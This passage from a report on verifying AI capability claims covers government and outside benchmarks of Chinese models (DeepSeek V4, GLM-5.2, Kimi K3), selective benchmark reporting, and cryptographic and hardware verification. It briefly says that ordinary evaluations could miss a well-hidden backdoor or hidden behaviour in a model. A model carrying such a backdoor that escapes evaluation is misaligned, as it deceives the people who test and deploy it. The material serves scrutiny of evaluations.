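| SMT 2025 (maths) | 96% | 94% |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
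| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |

V4 beats or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first six tests and trails by at least 14 points on the last three. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, as well as the tests within each area. Abstract reasoning and cyber each have only one test here, and PortBench is one of two in software, so the last three tests carry half the weight. Weighting all nine tests equally would have reduced that share to a third and probably produced a smaller gap.

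This pattern may have arisen because DeepSeek prepared for the well-known tests, or because the last three measure skills that V4 lacks. The two non-public tests are better protected against leaks, but outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which CAISI had not yet described in detail. CAISI also estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI gave V4 an overall rating of 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, V4 should have about a 39% chance.

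CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much access a government can have to its own country's models. CAISI tested American models through APIs with the companies' outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower the capability scores. Both the American models and the copy of GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers kept the safeguards trained into them. This makes the capability comparison fair, though the public versions of the American models may score lower. A tester in Beijing would be very unlikely to get the same access.

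CAISI also treated GLM-5.2 fairly in the maths tests by using the prompt Z.ai recommended, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. But it did not accept Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below even Opus 4.6.

The strongest criticism of CAISI concerns how the government presented its work. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His description fits the cyber results much better than the results of the knowledge tests. According to figures CAISI published in December, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 90.2% for the best American model. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weights model in the comparison, on six of the eight tests listed.

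Eric Hartford, the developer who spotted the renamed tensors in Yi, called the evaluation political in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) and pointed out that it had found no backdoor or spyware. But a test of ordinary behaviour would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

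CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is not neutral. Its official tasks include working "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. As with Xinhua Institute's rankings, this is a reason to check the results, but not to dismiss them. Anyone with enough computing power can check them by downloading the same Chinese models and repeating the public tests.

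Chinese institutions, including Xinhua Institute in 2023 and Tsinghua University in 2024, have also tested closed American models. The testers do not appear to have had access to versions with the safety filters switched off. Because OpenAI cut off API access from China, a Chinese tester may also have to use an intermediary, another company that could change the model or its settings.

### Kimi K3: the developer's scores and everyone else's

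Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not release the weights until 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. For those 11 days K3 was effectively a closed model, and outsiders could test it only through Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Six of the 12 wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

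The footnotes show that Moonshot ran some of the tests itself and copied other scores from leaderboards and rivals' announcements. On several coding tests, K3 ran in Moonshot's harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran in their own companies' harnesses. These results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, though they may fairly compare the products customers buy. On one coding test the harness made little difference, as K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's and 67.3 with a standard one.

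Developers other than Moonshot also copy scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weights models. Developers had rerun the models they compared with their own under a single set-up in only eight of the reports. They stated in only four that they had trained more than once, so readers of the others could not tell how much of a result was luck. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model read the reports and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a program checked against the text. The two models agreed well on whether developers had rerun the compared models, but the program could not check whether they had interpreted the quotations correctly.

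Outsiders rarely check published benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had published comparable results, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

K3 was famous enough to get more attention, and the outside results varied widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that it came second on the company's private set of office tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 was first in Arena's votes on web page design but far behind on FrontierMath's hardest problems. The British and American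 government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its cyber capabilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Outside test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web page design (Arena rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Private office tasks (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | about 39% | close to 90% for some models |
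| Software attacks that gained full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, average of the leading models |
| Simulated attack on a company network | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5, average of the leading models |

K3's strong result on the private office tasks is evidence that its good scores did not come only from leaked questions. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks still made the model look stronger than it was. As scaling01 pointed out, the selection left out cyber and serious maths, the two areas where outsiders found the largest gaps. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks (those that involve using tools over many steps).

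The choice of tests also determined how far behind K3 seemed to be. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Artificial Analysis index. An unofficial estimate of K3's score on Epoch AI's index gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), fits the first figure better than the second. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice.

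In the government test, the two institutes ran only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall cyber rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. A difference that large between two runs makes the size of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 less certain, but it does not undermine the conclusion about the best American models.

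The British institute UK AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were public. Few others could do the same, because K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. By contrast, Yi-34B at four bits per weight fitted on a gaming graphics card. Most outsiders who want to test a model of K3's size still have to use an API.

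### Proving a score without revealing the model

Cryptography could, in principle, let a company prove a score without giving anyone its weights. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes one method. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short file showing that the committed weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the file and mark the answers.

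A proof like this would settle whether the company had invented the score or used a different model. If the company also attached proofs to the answers it gave customers, customers could confirm that they were getting the model it had tested.

The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one machine would take about 146 days to prove the answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Newer methods and more machines would shorten this, but the largest models are more than a hundred times the size of that one.

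Even a free and instant proof could not show that a test was fair, because it would cover only the calculation, not the choice of questions or what the model saw in training. A company could prove a score on a benchmark its model had memorised, or test 27 versions of a model and prove only the best result. Google's headline comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU would have been just as uneven even if each score had come with a proof.

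Special hardware is a much cheaper alternative. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement of exactly what they ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to test a Llama model in a way that keeps the weights secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer.

Both sides then have to trust the chip's maker, which is awkward for a Chinese company when the maker is American. They also have to trust whoever has the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that secret keys could be extracted from such systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though the attack required physical access to the computer.

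### Tests that both countries could trust

American and British testers already work together, as they did on K3, and several other governments, though not China's, belong to an international network on AI measurement. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers, and perhaps by each other. States could use the same methods to check claims about capability.

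Companies have good reasons to object to foreign testing. Their weights are their most valuable secret, and a foreign tester with direct access might copy them. Even API access lets a tester collect thousands of answers, which a rival could use to train its own model. Testers also risk exposing secrets, because a cyber test reveals which attacks they know about and consider dangerous.

Governments worry that working with a rival could make the rival more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) concluded in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some areas carry more risk than others, and that verification methods and shared testing protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol can specify how many examples each model gets and whether it may search the web, and need not reveal anything about either side's models.

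A limited joint test would not need much more than that. Testers in each country could write half of the questions, publish a hash of them in advance, and put the full set to both countries' models in the same week with the same settings. They could then release all the questions and answers. Sealed hardware would be useful if a company feared that its rival was substituting a stronger model for the test. NIST has announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops ways to study data and models without handing them over, so some of the necessary technology may already be in development.

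A test of a closed model from another country could safely cover school subjects, translation and ordinary programming, which would have been enough to check most of the parity claims of 2023. Cyber attacks, where K3 was furthest behind and both governments have the most to hide, would be much harder to include.
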